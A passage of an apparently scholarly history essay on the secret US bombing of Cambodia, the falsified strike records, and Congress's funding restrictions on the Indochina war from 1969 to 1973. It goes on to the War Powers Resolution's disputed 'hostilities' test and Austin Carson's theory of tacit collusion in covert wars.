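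The words *TIME* quoted show that Laird approved real bombing raids meant partly to mislead reporters. They do not mention false coordinates or burned papers, so he may not have known how Knight's radar site hid the evidence. But he had approved a reporting procedure meant to hide the location of the strikes, which could hardly work unless somebody recorded a false location.

Wheeler's defence was more technical. Under American military law, falsifying a record is an offence only if there is "intent to deceive", and he argued that there was none because the important people in the chain of command knew the truth. His memorandum weakens this argument, since in it he plainly intended to deceive the press. The argument also holds only if a record is honest whenever the people who ordered the falsehood know about it, but the Air Force Secretary and the Senate were entitled to rely on those records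 too.

General Palmer thought the bombing was legitimate but objected to the deception. He wrote that the system had put the military in an impossible position, "having literally to lie publicly" about the raids. He also wrote that the secrecy had nothing to do with the enemy, who knew all about the raids, or with the safety of the crews.

### The failed article of impeachment

In July 1974 the House Judiciary Committee approved three articles of impeachment against Nixon, all connected with the Watergate burglary and its cover-up. Representative John Conyers proposed a fourth. It accused Nixon of making "false and misleading statements" to Congress about the bombing of Cambodia, and so undermining Congress's powers to declare war and fund the armed forces.

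Hardly anyone on the committee disputed the facts. Its Democratic chairman, Peter Rodino, wanted articles of impeachment that some Republicans could support and pressed Conyers to drop this one. Delbert Latta, a Republican, argued that in wartime some things do not belong on the front page of a newspaper. Walter Flowers, a Democrat, said the committee might as well impeach Lyndon Johnson posthumously over Vietnam and Laos. John Seiberling agreed that deceiving Congress about an act of war was serious, but he opposed impeaching Nixon for something that other presidents had done "with impunity" and for which Congress shared the blame.

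Robert Drinan, a Jesuit priest and antiwar Democrat, replied that the committee should choose articles by how serious the offence was, not "whether they will fly". On 30 July the committee rejected the article by 26 votes to 12, with every Republican and nine Democrats voting against it.

The vote did not clear Nixon of deceiving Congress, because many of the members who voted no were deciding whether the deception justified removing him. Some of them relied on precedent, much as officials had when they enlarged SOG's permissions. Congress had let earlier presidents get away with similar conduct, which made it harder to punish Nixon. Wayne Owens, who supported the article, wanted the committee to set a standard for future presidents and wars.

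### Did Sihanouk agree to the bombing?

Nixon's defenders argued that Sihanouk had privately accepted the raids. Nalty writes that Sihanouk seemed to have been hinting since Bowles's visit in January 1968 that he would not object to bombing if it stayed secret and endangered no Cambodians. Sihanouk had also offered to "shut my eyes" to hot pursuit in uninhabited areas, but the raids were not hot pursuit because they were planned days ahead and flown from Guam.

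Sihanouk's later conduct somewhat supports the argument. He dismissed press reports of the bombing, denying that American air strikes endangered Cambodian lives or property. In July 1969 he restored diplomatic relations with the United States, and in August he warmly received Senator Mike Mansfield in Phnom Penh.

He also had reasons to want secrecy. North Vietnam might have retaliated by taking control of more of his country if he had publicly endorsed the raids, and demanding an end to them would have damaged his improving relations with Washington.

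On 28 March 1969, ten days after the first raid, Sihanouk told a press conference that he had "always been opposed to the bombings". A member of the Judiciary Committee read out his words during the impeachment debate, in a transcript kept by the WPA Film Library. Sihanouk indignantly denied any agreement to let the Americans bomb his country, and said Cambodia had no better means of shooting at their aircraft than those it was already using. In 1973 he again denied requesting or authorising the raids, according to RallyPoint's *Senate begins investigations into secret bombing of Cambodia*.

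The planners did not act as if they had his consent either. In January 1969 the Joint Chiefs had recommended trying to persuade him to allow attacks, which would have been unnecessary if he had already agreed. Kissinger considered that Cambodia might object, and later wrote that he had "firmly anticipated" a reaction from Cambodia or North Vietnam.

Sihanouk probably tolerated raids that he could not stop, as he had tolerated hot pursuit. Such tolerance is much weaker than consent. Even by the American account, it depended on the safety of Cambodians, and he was free to withdraw it.

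### The people living near the bases

The Joint Chiefs knew villages lay near some of the bases, so they wanted evidence about noncombatants before approving each strike. Abrams valued SOG's ground patrols more for confirming that no Cambodians lived near a target than for assessing the damage. These precautions count in the military's favour, but Abrams's original assurance to Nixon had concerned only one headquarters and its surroundings, and the campaign grew to cover six areas.

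During the impeachment debate, Lawrence Hogan, a Republican who had visited the region, denied that the bombs had fallen on Cambodian citizens. He also said that nobody could see the borders through the jungle, according to a transcript in the WPA Film Library. Poor visibility is a weak defence of the raids, because the bombers crossed the border deliberately, guided by ground radar.

The secrecy made his claim about casualties hard to test. If a Cambodian family had complained in 1969 that B-52s had destroyed its home, an American official checking the ordinary records would have found the nearest strike listed in South Vietnam. The Intercept's *Excerpts from an exclusive archive of US military documents* includes a 2001 memorandum in which Wayne Thompson, an air force historian, wrote that he knew of no official estimate of civilian casualties from American air operations in Cambodia between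 1969 and 1973.

### The legislators who knew

The administration had told a few members of Congress. Nalty names five who had received information by the summer of 1969: Senators John Stennis and Richard Russell, and Representatives Mendel Rivers, Gerald Ford and Leslie Arends. In the impeachment debate reproduced in the WPA Film Library's *Impeachment Hearings. House Judiciary Committee, July 30, 1974*, Elizabeth Holtzman and a member of the committee's staff listed nine, three of whom had since died.

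According to Holtzman, Stennis said that he did not recall a specific briefing and certainly did not remember being told how massive the bombing was. Arends could not remember being told but thought he might have been. The staff member noted that none of the nine had definitively contradicted the claim, and that he had no evidence of any restriction on passing the information along. Caldwell Butler, a Republican, said "We can't impeach ourselves, yet" and concluded that Congress had to share responsibility through its leaders.

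Butler had a point about the leaders, who could have asked questions and apparently did not. But Congress acts through votes and committees, and privately telling nine of its 535 members did not let the rest debate the raids. Stennis chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, but the records it received on request in 1973 still omitted the raids.

### Why this was not a loophole

No American statute prohibited the bombing when it began in March 1969. Nixon could have defended it openly then by arguing, as Stevenson did a year later, that North Vietnam controlled the target areas, though this defense would have relied on a contested reading of the law.

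Hanoi could hardly expose the raids, because it denied having troops in Cambodia. Its silence made the secret easier to keep, but the bombing still exceeded the limits the United States claimed to observe.

The officers who managed Lao military aid from Bangkok were using a loophole, so they could put their true location on every document and still comply with the Protocol's ban on foreign troops in Laos. An accurate report of a Menu mission in Cambodia, however, would have shown American bombers attacking a country whose neutrality their government professed to respect, and the existing limits made no exception for that. Menu was therefore a breach, and it could continue in secret only as long as officers like Knight kept filling in false coordinates.

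## Congress closes one gap after another, 1969 to 1973

When Congress began passing limits on the war in December 1969, most of its members did not know that B-52s were bombing Cambodia. They knew something about the fighting in Laos and did not want another land war there. The Constitution gives Congress control of federal spending, so Congress's main tool was a clause in a spending bill that forbade officials to pay for a named activity. Most of the later clauses prohibited something Congress had already seen the executive branch do.

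### December 1969: no "ground combat troops" in Laos

On 15 December 1969 the Senate met in closed session to discuss Laos and an amendment from Senators John Sherman Cooper and Mike Mansfield. The amendment, printed in the Congressional Record (1969), limited defence money for local forces in Laos and Thailand to supplies, equipment, facilities and training. Because it listed what was allowed, it might have ruled out everything else, including American air strikes in support of the Lao army.

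The Senate instead voted 73 to 17 to adopt a substitute from Senator Frank Church. The final wording barred the use of any money "appropriated by this Act" to finance "the introduction of American ground combat troops into Laos or Thailand", according to *Deschler's Precedents*, a compilation of House precedents from the U.S. Government Publishing Office.

In March 1970, Secretary of State Rogers sent the embassy in Bangkok a message explaining what the law still allowed, which is summarised in *USSAG/7AF in Thailand (1973-1975)*, an official air force history (Morita, 1979). American troops already in Thailand could stay, and the services could rotate new men into their posts. Combat troops could still land there for exercises, and the air war in Laos could go on as before. Rogers suggested that if the president wanted to send infantry into Laos, he might look for money in another appropriation,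 challenge the law's constitutionality or go back to Congress.

This reading was mostly fair. Church had told the Senate that he was not trying to "repeal the past or roll back the present". Senator Jacob Javits told the Thai foreign minister that the Senate wanted to be consulted about military action beyond what the administration was already doing. The law's supporters had meant to leave the bombing of Laos alone, so it was not a loophole. Rogers's remark about other appropriations did point to a loophole, because the ban covered only the money in a single act.

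The ban also covered only Americans. In March 1970 Souvanna asked for Thai infantry and more Thai artillery to fight in northern Laos. According to a CIA memorandum of February 1971, the Defense Department ran the programme, and the CIA passed the money through its Vientiane station to a Thai unit at Udorn.

### October 1970: the Fulbright proviso and the Thai battalions

Senator J. William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, challenged the practice of paying other countries' soldiers. Clause A of the military procurement act of October 1970 allowed the Defense Department to support Vietnamese and "other free world forces", the American term for allied troops helping South Vietnam. Clause B allowed it to support "local forces in Laos and Thailand".

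Under Fulbright's proviso, nothing in clause A authorised money to "support Vietnamese or other free world forces in actions designed to provide military support" to the governments of Cambodia or Laos. In the final negotiations, House and Senate negotiators deleted the words "in Vietnam" after "free world forces", so the proviso applied wherever the allied troops were serving.

But the proviso did not apply to clause B. A Thai soldier in Laos who belonged to the Lao army could count as part of a local force. The CIA memorandum, written four months after the act, listed the programmes that the proviso might affect. Three Thai infantry battalions and two artillery units were serving around Long Tieng. Two irregular units of 550 men each had gone to the Bolovens Plateau in the south in late 1970, and five more were in training. The memorandum also recorded whether each programme helped the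 war in South Vietnam. By its account, the southern units did because they attacked the supply routes. The northern units did not help directly, but they had been in action before Fulbright proposed his amendment.

In a public statement of 9 August 1971, which survives in CIA's *Preparation of Material for Senate Floor Arguments Against New Section 515*, the government said the Thais in Laos were volunteers, many of them from border areas and "ethnically indistinguishable from the Lao". It said they had enrolled in the Lao forces and served under Lao command. In December 1969 the executive had told the Senate, "we complied with the Geneva Agreements", but the government now claimed a right to "withhold complete compliance" with the 1962 agreement because North Vietnam had broken it.

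Two Senate investigators, James Lowenstein and Richard Moose, went to Laos and Thailand in January 1972 and described the Thai force differently. The Thai army recruited the men from all over Thailand and, the investigators learned, made no special effort to find ethnic Lao. The men went to Laos and served there in separate Thai units, with regular Thai officers and sergeants leading each battalion. According to the investigators' report, American officials contended that these officers and sergeants resigned from the Thai army first, but the State Department censored the rest of that sentence before publication. The officers received Lao names and identity cards.

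The CIA paid the force at Udorn through Thai officers. A private earned about $75 a month, nearly three times a regular Thai private's pay. The men were not subject to ordinary military discipline, and about 30 per cent had left. Souvanna and the Americans had agreed on a limit of 25 or 26 battalions, which the investigators estimated would cost about $100 million a year.

Lowenstein and Moose wrote that American officials knew well why it mattered whether the Thais were volunteers, because the law prohibited support for third-country forces in Laos. The enlisted men may really have been volunteers, and Souvanna had asked for them, but the officers are harder to count as "local forces". A Thai officer leading a Thai unit needed Lao papers under a false name only because a true description of him would have raised the question of the proviso.

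### The "Vietnamization" exception

The administration also had a more general answer to Fulbright, a "Vietnamization caveat" inserted by the House. Smith (1971), in *Symington Amendment*, a memorandum to Kissinger, reported that the caveat had "neutralized the impact of the Fulbright amendment". K. Wayne Smith worked for the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff, although the memorandum is in the CIA's online archive and people sometimes take it for a CIA assessment.

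Vietnamization was Nixon's policy of handing the ground war to the South Vietnamese so that American troops could leave. Smith did not quote the caveat, and the October 1970 text has no such exception. He most likely meant a passage that Morita found in later versions of the law. It allowed any action needed for the "safe and orderly withdrawal or disengagement" of American forces from Southeast Asia, or for the release of American prisoners.

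An official could use the exception by arguing that helping the Lao or Cambodian government protected the American withdrawal. North Vietnamese troops fighting in either country were not fighting in South Vietnam, and if either government collapsed, those troops could move to South Vietnam and endanger the departing Americans. The first part of this argument applied to almost any battle in Laos or Cambodia, so the exception could cover most of what Fulbright had tried to stop.

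On 21 July 1971, Smith suggested using this argument to persuade Congress. He wrote that air operations over northern Laos "might be justified on a primarily Vietnamization rationale", but warned that winning Congress over would not be simple. The next day the ambassador to Laos, McMurtrie Godley, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the northern war tied down two enemy divisions that could otherwise go to South Vietnam or Cambodia. Under Secretary of State Alexis Johnson added that without American support for the Thai volunteers and other forces, Laos would undoubtedly collapse, which would harm Vietnamization.

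They may have been right about the divisions. But Smith reported that he was "shocked" to learn from the committee's staff what Congress had intended. He wrote that it differed considerably from what lawyers at State and Defense had led him to believe, and that they had put the White House in an "absolutely untenable" position.

### January 1971: Cooper-Church and the air war in Cambodia

In March 1970 General Lon Nol overthrew Sihanouk. Lon Nol's government was soon fighting the North Vietnamese and the Khmer Rouge, the Cambodian communists. After Nixon sent American troops into Cambodia at the end of April, Cooper and Church proposed an amendment to keep the United States out of a Cambodian war.

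An early draft of the Cooper-Church amendment would have partly banned American air support in Cambodia, and popular accounts often credit the amendment itself with banning that support. CIA's *Cooper-Church Amendment* (1970), a legal memorandum, quotes the draft's four prohibitions. The first three would have barred the United States from keeping forces in Cambodia, paying Americans to instruct Cambodian troops or fight alongside them, and hiring anyone else to do either job. The fourth would have banned "any combat activity in the air above Cambodia in support of Cambodian forces".

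The Senate passed a version of this by 58 votes to 37, but the House shelved it by 237 to 153, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Restrictions on U.S. Military Operations in Vietnam, Cambodia, Laos, Somalia*. Six months later a much shorter version became law as section 7 of the *Special Foreign Assistance Act of 1971*, which Nixon signed on 5 January 1971. It barred the use of money under "this or any other Act" to send American ground combat troops into Cambodia or to supply the country's "military forces" with American advisers there. The phrase "any other Act" closed the gap Rogers had noticed in 1970. The shorter version dropped the earlier bans on air combat and on hiring other fighters. The same act authorised another $85 million in military aid for Cambodia.

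The air campaign, code-named Freedom Deal, had begun in May 1970 and continued after the American troops left. Nixon announced on 30 June that American aircraft would attack enemy troops and supplies moving through Cambodia towards South Vietnam. He said the purpose was to protect American forces in South Vietnam. The first bombing zone ran about 30 miles into Cambodia, but commanders soon had permission to bomb beyond it. In practice, the strikes also helped Lon Nol's army in its own battles.

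Freedom Deal therefore did not violate Cooper-Church as enacted. Even the draft version might not have stopped it, because a pilot who bombed a North Vietnamese column could say he was protecting Americans in Vietnam, even if the same bombs saved a Cambodian garrison. To enforce that version, Congress would have had to prove the purpose of each strike.

### February 1971: the South Vietnamese attack in Laos

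A month after Nixon signed Cooper-Church, about 17,000 South Vietnamese troops crossed into Laos in Operation Lam Son 719 to cut the Ho Chi Minh Trail near Tchepone. Congress had by then renewed the ban on American ground combat troops in Laos, so American infantry and engineers reopened the road to the border and stopped there. American artillery fired into Laos from the South Vietnamese side.

American helicopters crossed the border to carry the South Vietnamese into battle, supply them and evacuate the wounded, while American bombers and fighters attacked the defenders. The administration did not regard the crews as ground combat troops because they were in the air. The American advisers who normally served with South Vietnamese units stayed behind, so South Vietnamese officers who were used to their help had to direct American air strikes by radio themselves.

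North Vietnam brought up tanks, artillery and large numbers of anti-aircraft guns. The South Vietnamese reached Tchepone but withdrew after about six weeks with heavy losses, and more than a hundred American helicopters were destroyed or damaged beyond repair. The Lao government expressed regret at the incursion and mainly blamed North Vietnam.

The operation also did not violate the Fulbright proviso, because the South Vietnamese were attacking a supply route into their own country, not helping Souvanna. The statutes kept American infantry out of the battle, as Congress intended, but other Americans still fought in it. South Vietnam could hardly have attempted the operation without American helicopters.

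### The 1971 spending ceiling on Laos

Since the executive kept finding activities that a ban did not name, Senator Stuart Symington tried to limit total spending. His amendment of October 1971 capped spending on Laos at $200 million for the year to June 1972. It covered "any operation, project, or program of any kind", whoever carried it out, so relabelling Thai soldiers or moving their pay to another agency would not have avoided the cap. Symington exempted air attacks on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, to avoid the charge that he was endangering the withdrawal from Vietnam. The cap did cover the bombing of northern Laos, which he thought had little to do with Vietnam.

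The debate showed how little Congress had known. Maury (1971), a note from the CIA's legislative counsel, forwarded the printed record of the debate to the agency's director. In that record, Symington explained that the Defense Department had asked for new spending authority each year, and that senators had taken the request as a rough guide to the programme's size.

| Fiscal year | Military aid for Laos as presented to the committee | Actual or planned cost |
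|---|---|---|
| 1970 | $74.2 million | $146.4 million |
| 1971 | $117.3 million | $162.2 million |
| 1972 | $125.8 million | $252.1 million |

The US programme in Laos for 1972 came to $490.2 million, including $143.4 million for air support away from the Ho Chi Minh Trail. Until that year the public had known only about roughly $52 million in economic aid. Senator Stennis disputed much of what Symington said about secrecy and insisted that the activities in Laos had broken no law.

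Congress passed a ceiling that November, but it raised the figure to $350 million and exempted American combat air operations throughout Laos. Without the air support, the planned programme cost $346.8 million, so the ceiling cut almost nothing at first. The administration now had to report what it spent and could not let the ground programme grow unnoticed, but the most expensive part of the war remained outside the ceiling.

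### February 1972: advisers to the police, and a ban that never passed

Cooper-Church had banned advisers to Cambodian "military forces", which left room for Americans to train police or a paramilitary militia. The next foreign aid act, U.S. Congress' *Foreign Assistance Act of 1971* (1972), became law on 7 February 1972 and extended the ban to "military, paramilitary, police, or other security or intelligence forces".

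It also limited spending on Cambodia to $341 million for the fiscal year and the number of official Americans in the country to 200 at any one time. The United States could pay no more than 85 third-country nationals there, which prevented it from building up a paid foreign force as it had in Laos. But the spending limit did not apply to combat air operations, and airmen on missions that began outside Cambodia did not count toward the limit of 200.

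Sources disagree about whether the act contained a much stronger restriction. Morita writes that section 513 barred American agencies from financing military operations by foreign forces outside their own country, in Laos, North Vietnam or Thailand, unless Congress specifically permitted it. This would have ended the Thai programme unless Congress voted for it. According to the CIA file of 1972, House and Senate negotiators deleted the provision.

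Section 513, as enacted, concerns military aid to Thailand and does not mention foreign forces fighting elsewhere. *22 U.S.C. § 2321f* (2013), a U.S. Code note on the section's later history, describes it the same way, and Congress's *Foreign Assistance Act of 1973* (1973) only added Laos to it. The ban on foreign forces was numbered 513 in the Senate's bill, which probably explains Morita's mistake.

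Senator Clifford Case, the provision's sponsor, agreed on the Senate floor to drop three of the six countries it named. Stennis let the rest pass because he thought a proper argument about Laos would need a closed session. He said the negotiators could consider the facts, and they removed the provision.

Case tried again in 1972 with a new section 515. One of the executive's objections in the CIA file was that the section might prevent a victim of aggression from "engaging in hot pursuit". The draft covered money under "any provision of law". If officials could not get the section removed, or the word "Laos" struck from it, their fallback was to change this phrase to "the provisions of this Act", provided that aid to Laos stayed in the defence budget. The Thai battalions were paid from that budget, so the ban would have passed without covering its main target. The Senate Foreign Relations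 Committee's *Foreign Assistance Act of 1973* shows that its sponsors were still seeking control over payments to foreign forces, this time those operating in Thailand.

### The equipment team in Phnom Penh

The law allowed the United States to give Cambodia weapons but not to advise the soldiers who received them. A Military Equipment Delivery Team in Phnom Penh managed the deliveries. Its members had to check what the Cambodian army needed and whether it was using the equipment, which is close to what an adviser does.

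Morita reports that the team was "extremely circumspect" and made sure nobody could interpret its work as advice. When the Cambodian army began to fail in early 1975, the team's members sympathised but felt legally unable to help. The embassy counted the Americans in the country every day, and air force historians could not enter Phnom Penh until the same number of people had left.

In March 1974, *Our Cambodian Interests*, an unsigned editorial in the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson, relayed press reports that an American officer was acting as a combat adviser, and practically as commander, to government troops at the besieged port of Kampot. Junior Cambodian officers told reporters that Americans often planned strategy around the capital. The American military attaché denied any illegal activity. Forty-one senators co-sponsored Alan Cranston's call for an investigation. Cranston said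 Congress had "underrated the administration's cunning".

Both accounts could be true, because the editorial did not say that the officer at Kampot belonged to the delivery team. The team may have obeyed the law carefully while someone else in the mission broke it. Morita had access to the records and described the delivery team, but someone giving illegal advice would have had little reason to write it down. The editorial was second-hand and hostile to the administration, but it relied on reports from journalists in the field. If those reports were accurate, the work at Kampot was a breach, because directing troops in battle is advice under any interpretation of the law.

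The air force found a way to give some of this help without putting anyone on the ground. In Vietnam, American advisers had told local commanders which bombs to ask for and how close to their own men the bombs could safely fall. General John Vogt, who commanded the air war from Thailand, complained in July 1973 that Cambodian units "make the same mistakes over and over again" and that the law stopped him from correcting them. So he sent specialists to circle overhead in a command aircraft and make many of the judgements that advisers had made in Vietnam. He said he was trying to "operate entirely from the air since we are prohibited from operating from the ground."

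### July 1973: why the cut-off worked

The United States and North Vietnam signed a ceasefire for Vietnam in Paris on 27 January 1973. By the end of March, the last American troops had left South Vietnam and North Vietnam had returned its American prisoners. This removed the two conditions the old exception depended on. In February, lawyers at the Bangkok embassy had advised that bombing in Laos and Cambodia was legal while the withdrawal and the release of prisoners continued. By their reasoning, the bombing should have stopped in April unless the United States resumed its war in Vietnam.

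The bombing of Cambodia continued, and on 30 April Rogers sent the Senate Foreign Relations Committee a new justification. Article 20 of the Paris agreement required foreign troops to leave Cambodia, and North Vietnam had not complied. Rogers argued that the president had lawfully bombed Cambodia before the US withdrawal and that his constitutional power to do so had not expired with it. He said the bombing was meant to enforce the agreement and preserve the settlement in South Vietnam. On this argument, the bombing needed no statutory exception and could go on until there was a ceasefire in Cambodia.

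Congress responded with an outright ban. In late June Nixon vetoed a spending bill that would have ended the bombing at once, and the House failed to override him. But the fiscal year ended on 30 June and the government needed new money to keep operating, so Nixon accepted a compromise that allowed six more weeks of bombing. The joint resolution he signed on 1 July prohibited the government, from 15 August, from spending any funds "directly or indirectly" on combat by American forces "in or over or from off the shores of" the two Vietnams, Laos or Cambodia.

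This wording left little room for legal argument. "Over" covered the air force, and "from off the shores" covered ships and carrier aircraft. Because the text named all four countries, commanders could not move an operation across a border to avoid the ban. "Directly or indirectly" made it hard to hide the spending in another programme. The ban no longer depended on a strike's purpose, so the government could not claim an exception for protecting a withdrawal or for any other aim.

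Political conditions, as well as the wording, made the restriction effective. Nixon had agreed to the date, and the Watergate investigation had weakened him. American troops were no longer in Vietnam, so he could not accuse Congress of abandoning them. The restriction was also in the legislation that kept the government running, which made it hard to veto. If Congress had passed the same sentence in 1970, Nixon would probably have vetoed it successfully.

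Representative Elizabeth Holtzman and several air force officers had sued to stop the bombing of Cambodia, and a federal judge in New York ruled in July that it was unconstitutional. The appeals court reversed him, partly because it read the August deadline as congressional approval of the bombing until then. On 6 August a B-52 mistakenly bombed Neak Luong, a government-held town, and killed more than a hundred people. The bombing stopped on 15 August, according to the Congressional Research Service.

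A later appropriation might still have paid for new bombing, because the negotiators had removed the word "hereafter", which the Senate had wanted in the ban. In October Congress extended the ban, then passed a permanent version that covered funds "heretofore or hereafter appropriated" and required specific authorisation for any involvement in "hostilities" in the four countries.

### After 15 August

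The cut-off ended American combat, but the United States kept sending weapons and ammunition to Lon Nol's army. From autumn 1974, civilian crews employed by a contractor, Bird Air, flew air force transport planes into Phnom Penh, much as Air America's pilots had supplied the Hmong. The ban on combat by American forces did not apply because the crews were only delivering supplies. Congress knew about the aid and voted money for it.

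Nixon had secretly promised the South Vietnamese president, Nguyen Van Thieu, "swift and severe retaliatory action" if North Vietnam broke the Paris agreement. When North Vietnam launched its final offensive in 1975, Gerald Ford was president and large American air forces were still based in Thailand. Morita, who plainly regretted it, writes that they "remained fettered" because the president would not act without Congress. The ban held even as Phnom Penh fell on 17 April and Saigon on 30 April.

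The ban did not hold in every case. In May 1975 Cambodian forces seized an American merchant ship, the *Mayaguez*. Ford sent marines to an island off Cambodia and ordered air strikes on the mainland, relying on his constitutional powers. The literal wording of the statutes covered this operation, but Congress largely applauded it and nobody enforced the statutes.

### The War Powers Resolution and "hostilities"

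On 7 November 1973 Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over Nixon's veto. It applied to future wars anywhere. A president who sends forces into hostilities, or where hostilities are imminent, must report to Congress within 48 hours. He must withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress authorises them to stay, but he can take up to 30 more days if safe withdrawal requires it.

Several provisions addressed methods used in Indochina. Assigning Americans to command, coordinate or accompany a foreign army, regular or irregular, counts as introducing American forces if that army is fighting or about to fight. This would have covered the men who accompanied Vang Pao's units, at least if they were members of the armed forces. Presidents also may not treat an appropriation as permission for a war unless it expressly gives that permission.

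But the 60-day period begins only if there are "hostilities", a word Congress did not define. A House committee had preferred it to "armed conflict" because it was broader and could include a dangerous confrontation before anyone fired. In 1975 lawyers for the State and Defense Departments proposed a narrower definition: a situation in which American units are actively exchanging fire with enemy units.

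President Obama relied on a similar reading in Libya. American aircraft and missiles began attacking Muammar Gaddafi's forces on 19 March 2011, and NATO soon took command. By June the 60 days had passed. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, told the Senate that the operation did not amount to hostilities. He argued that the mission was limited, no American had died, no ground troops were present, escalation was unlikely and American forces were using modest means. Senior lawyers at the Justice and Defense Departments had reportedly disagreed. The House refused to authorise the operation by 295 votes to 123, but the same day it rejected a bill to restrict funding for it.

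Koh had some support for his reading, since Congress had left the word vague and earlier administrations had treated minor clashes as outside it. But the same Congress had used "hostilities" in its permanent ban on fighting in Indochina, three weeks before it passed the War Powers Resolution in November. In that ban, which replaced one written to stop bombing, the word plainly included action "over" a country and from ships offshore. It is hard to believe that Congress meant the same word to exclude an air campaign in the Resolution.

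The Trump administration took this reading further in 2025. On 2 September American forces began destroying boats in the Caribbean that the administration said were carrying drugs. By the time the 60 days ran out in early November, more than sixty people had died. The head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, Elliot Gaiser, told members of Congress that the resolution did not apply. The administration argued that drones carried out most of the strikes, from too far away for the boats' crews to endanger any American. Koh had relied on several factors together, including the limited use of force. If danger to Americans is the main test, the resolution is least likely to apply to the most one-sided attacks.

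Another dispute followed in January 2026, after American forces entered Caracas and seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Senate voted 52 to 47 to take up a measure requiring congressional approval for further military action there. Republican leaders then argued that the measure was not entitled to a fast-track vote because American troops were no longer engaged in hostilities in Venezuela. They won 51 to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie.

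## Did the loopholes preserve the limits or destroy them?

Congress came to see the secret fighting in Laos and Cambodia as a way to escape its control. Some scholars of covert war argue that the secrecy may have kept the war smaller, because the great powers did not have to admit what they were doing in Indochina and so were under less pressure to fight each other over it.

### Why rivals keep each other's secrets

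The political scientist Austin Carson argues in *Secret Wars* (2018) that governments often hide their part in foreign wars to keep those wars from growing. In an interview with E-International Relations (*Austin Carson*, 2019), he traces the practice to the First World War, which showed leaders how easily a regional war could spread. A war could grow because leaders miscalculated or because people at home pressed them to hit back harder.

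His argument starts with a government that secretly sends forces into another country's war. Rival great powers almost always find out, but the public does not. If a rival exposes the operation, it will face demands at home to retaliate, and the intervening government will conclude that the rival cares little about keeping the war limited. If the rival says nothing, it can respond mildly or not at all, and each government has some evidence that the other wants to contain the war.

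Carson calls this collusion, although Winter-Levy (2019), in *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret*, notes that Carson mostly means tacit cooperation. Denial can be useful even after journalists have uncovered an operation, because refusing to admit it still signals that the government doesn't want a public confrontation. Carson's theory covers only sustained covert campaigns in wars that could plausibly draw in the great powers.

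Carson tested his theory on interventions in Spain, Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan. Goddard (2020), in *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars*, introduces three reviews of his book. In one, John Schuessler reports that the theory is right about 12 of 16 interventions, both in what governments did and in how they came to do it. That is a good score, though Carson judged the cases himself.

### Soviet pilots over Korea

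Stalin did not want a war with the United States, but China had no air force to protect its troops as they crossed the Yalu into Korea. The historian Kathryn Weathersby explains in American RadioWorks' *Avoiding World War III* that Soviet air units began fighting in November 1950. Their planes had Chinese markings and the pilots wore Chinese uniforms. The pilots had orders to speak Korean on the radio, but they did not do so for long. They also had to avoid territory held by United Nations forces, where a crashed pilot would have revealed Soviet involvement. Schuessler puts the total Soviet deployment, including anti-aircraft crews, at 40,000 to 70,000 people.

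American eavesdroppers soon detected the Soviet pilots. *Russian pilots identified in Korean War* (1951), a March intelligence report by the air force's listening service, described urgent conversations in excellent Russian between fighter pilots and ground controllers. According to the CIA's *Analysis reveals Soviet pilots engaged in 75 percent of Korean air combat* (1952), the service later analysed intercepts from March to May 1952 and concluded that Soviet pilots were flying about three-quarters of the MiG-15 jets in combat.

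That summer, the State Department's *Communist Capabilities and Probable Courses of Action in Korea*, an American intelligence estimate, described a "de facto air war" between the United Nations and the Soviet Union. According to the estimate, Moscow almost certainly believed it could send more aircraft to North Korea without serious risk of a wider war, but probably did not think it could send Soviet crews over UN-held territory without a grave risk of global war.

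Weathersby says Truman kept the Soviet pilots secret to avoid a public outcry for war with the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy writes that the American government kept the secret until it declassified a batch of intelligence documents about half a century later. There was at least one hint of the pilots' involvement in April 1953, when the American commander offered money to any enemy pilot who delivered a modern combat aircraft. Cutler (1953) records in *Memorandum by the Special Assistant to the President for National Security Affairs* that the leaflets advertising the offer were in Russian as well as Chinese and Korean.

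Korea is strong evidence for Carson because the secrecy accompanied a real restriction on the fighting. The Soviet Union secretly fought in a war it claimed to be out of, but its pilots stayed away from UN lines. American pilots had orders not to chase them across the Yalu. Carson's earlier article on the case, *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015), describes secrecy as a "device for creating sustainable limits in war".

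He also concedes a drawback. A government that expects its rival to keep quiet runs less risk by intervening, and may intervene more readily.

### The understanding on Laos

In Laos, the closest thing to an agreed silence was Harriman and Sullivan's informal understanding with Pushkin. Country Studies describes it as Soviet toleration of American activity that stayed technically within the Protocol, but cites no document. Castle gives a different version, which he attributes to a former State Department official. In his account, the Soviet Union took responsibility for the communist side's compliance and was to prevent North Vietnam from using Laos as a corridor to the South. Britain and the United States were to be responsible for the non-communist side.

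These are different bargains. Under one, Moscow would look away, and under the other it would enforce the settlement, which it soon proved unable or unwilling to do. Leonard Unger, soon to be ambassador in Vientiane, was sure Harriman believed he had a firm Soviet commitment. Perhaps Pushkin said both, or perhaps Country Studies describes how the promise worked in practice. Since neither account is a first-hand record, the Soviet government's behaviour is a better guide.

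The Soviet Union largely withdrew from Laos. On 2 December 1962 it ended its airlift there and handed nine transport planes to the coalition government. When Harriman raised North Vietnam's violations in Moscow in July 1963, Khrushchev told him, by Harriman's account, "I have no interest in Laos." The withdrawal fits Carson's theory, but it could also be explained by Soviet leaders having larger worries, such as Cuba and Berlin.

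William Colby, who ran the CIA's clandestine work in the Far East, pointed out that North Vietnam had never acknowledged its own troops in Laos, so it could hardly present them to the inspectors to be counted as they left. Hanoi's radio accused the Americans of violating the Protocol, but a thorough inquiry into foreign soldiers in Laos would have found far more Vietnamese than Americans.

Kissinger considered these effects when a Senate committee wanted to publish closed-session testimony on Laos. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, he advised Nixon against publication. He warned that it would help North Vietnam document American violations without admitting its own, and make it harder for the Soviet Union to remain on fairly friendly terms with the Lao government. This reasoning, which Kissinger recorded at the time, is close to Carson's mechanism.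 But he also accused the senators of trying to undermine existing commitments, so he was protecting the policy from its opponents at home as well.

The silence also hurt the United States militarily, because it left North Vietnam in control of the Ho Chi Minh Trail. Walt Rostow, who worked for both Kennedy and Johnson, later called Kennedy's failure to act promptly against the violations "the greatest single error" in American policy of the 1960s.

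### Would an open war have spread?

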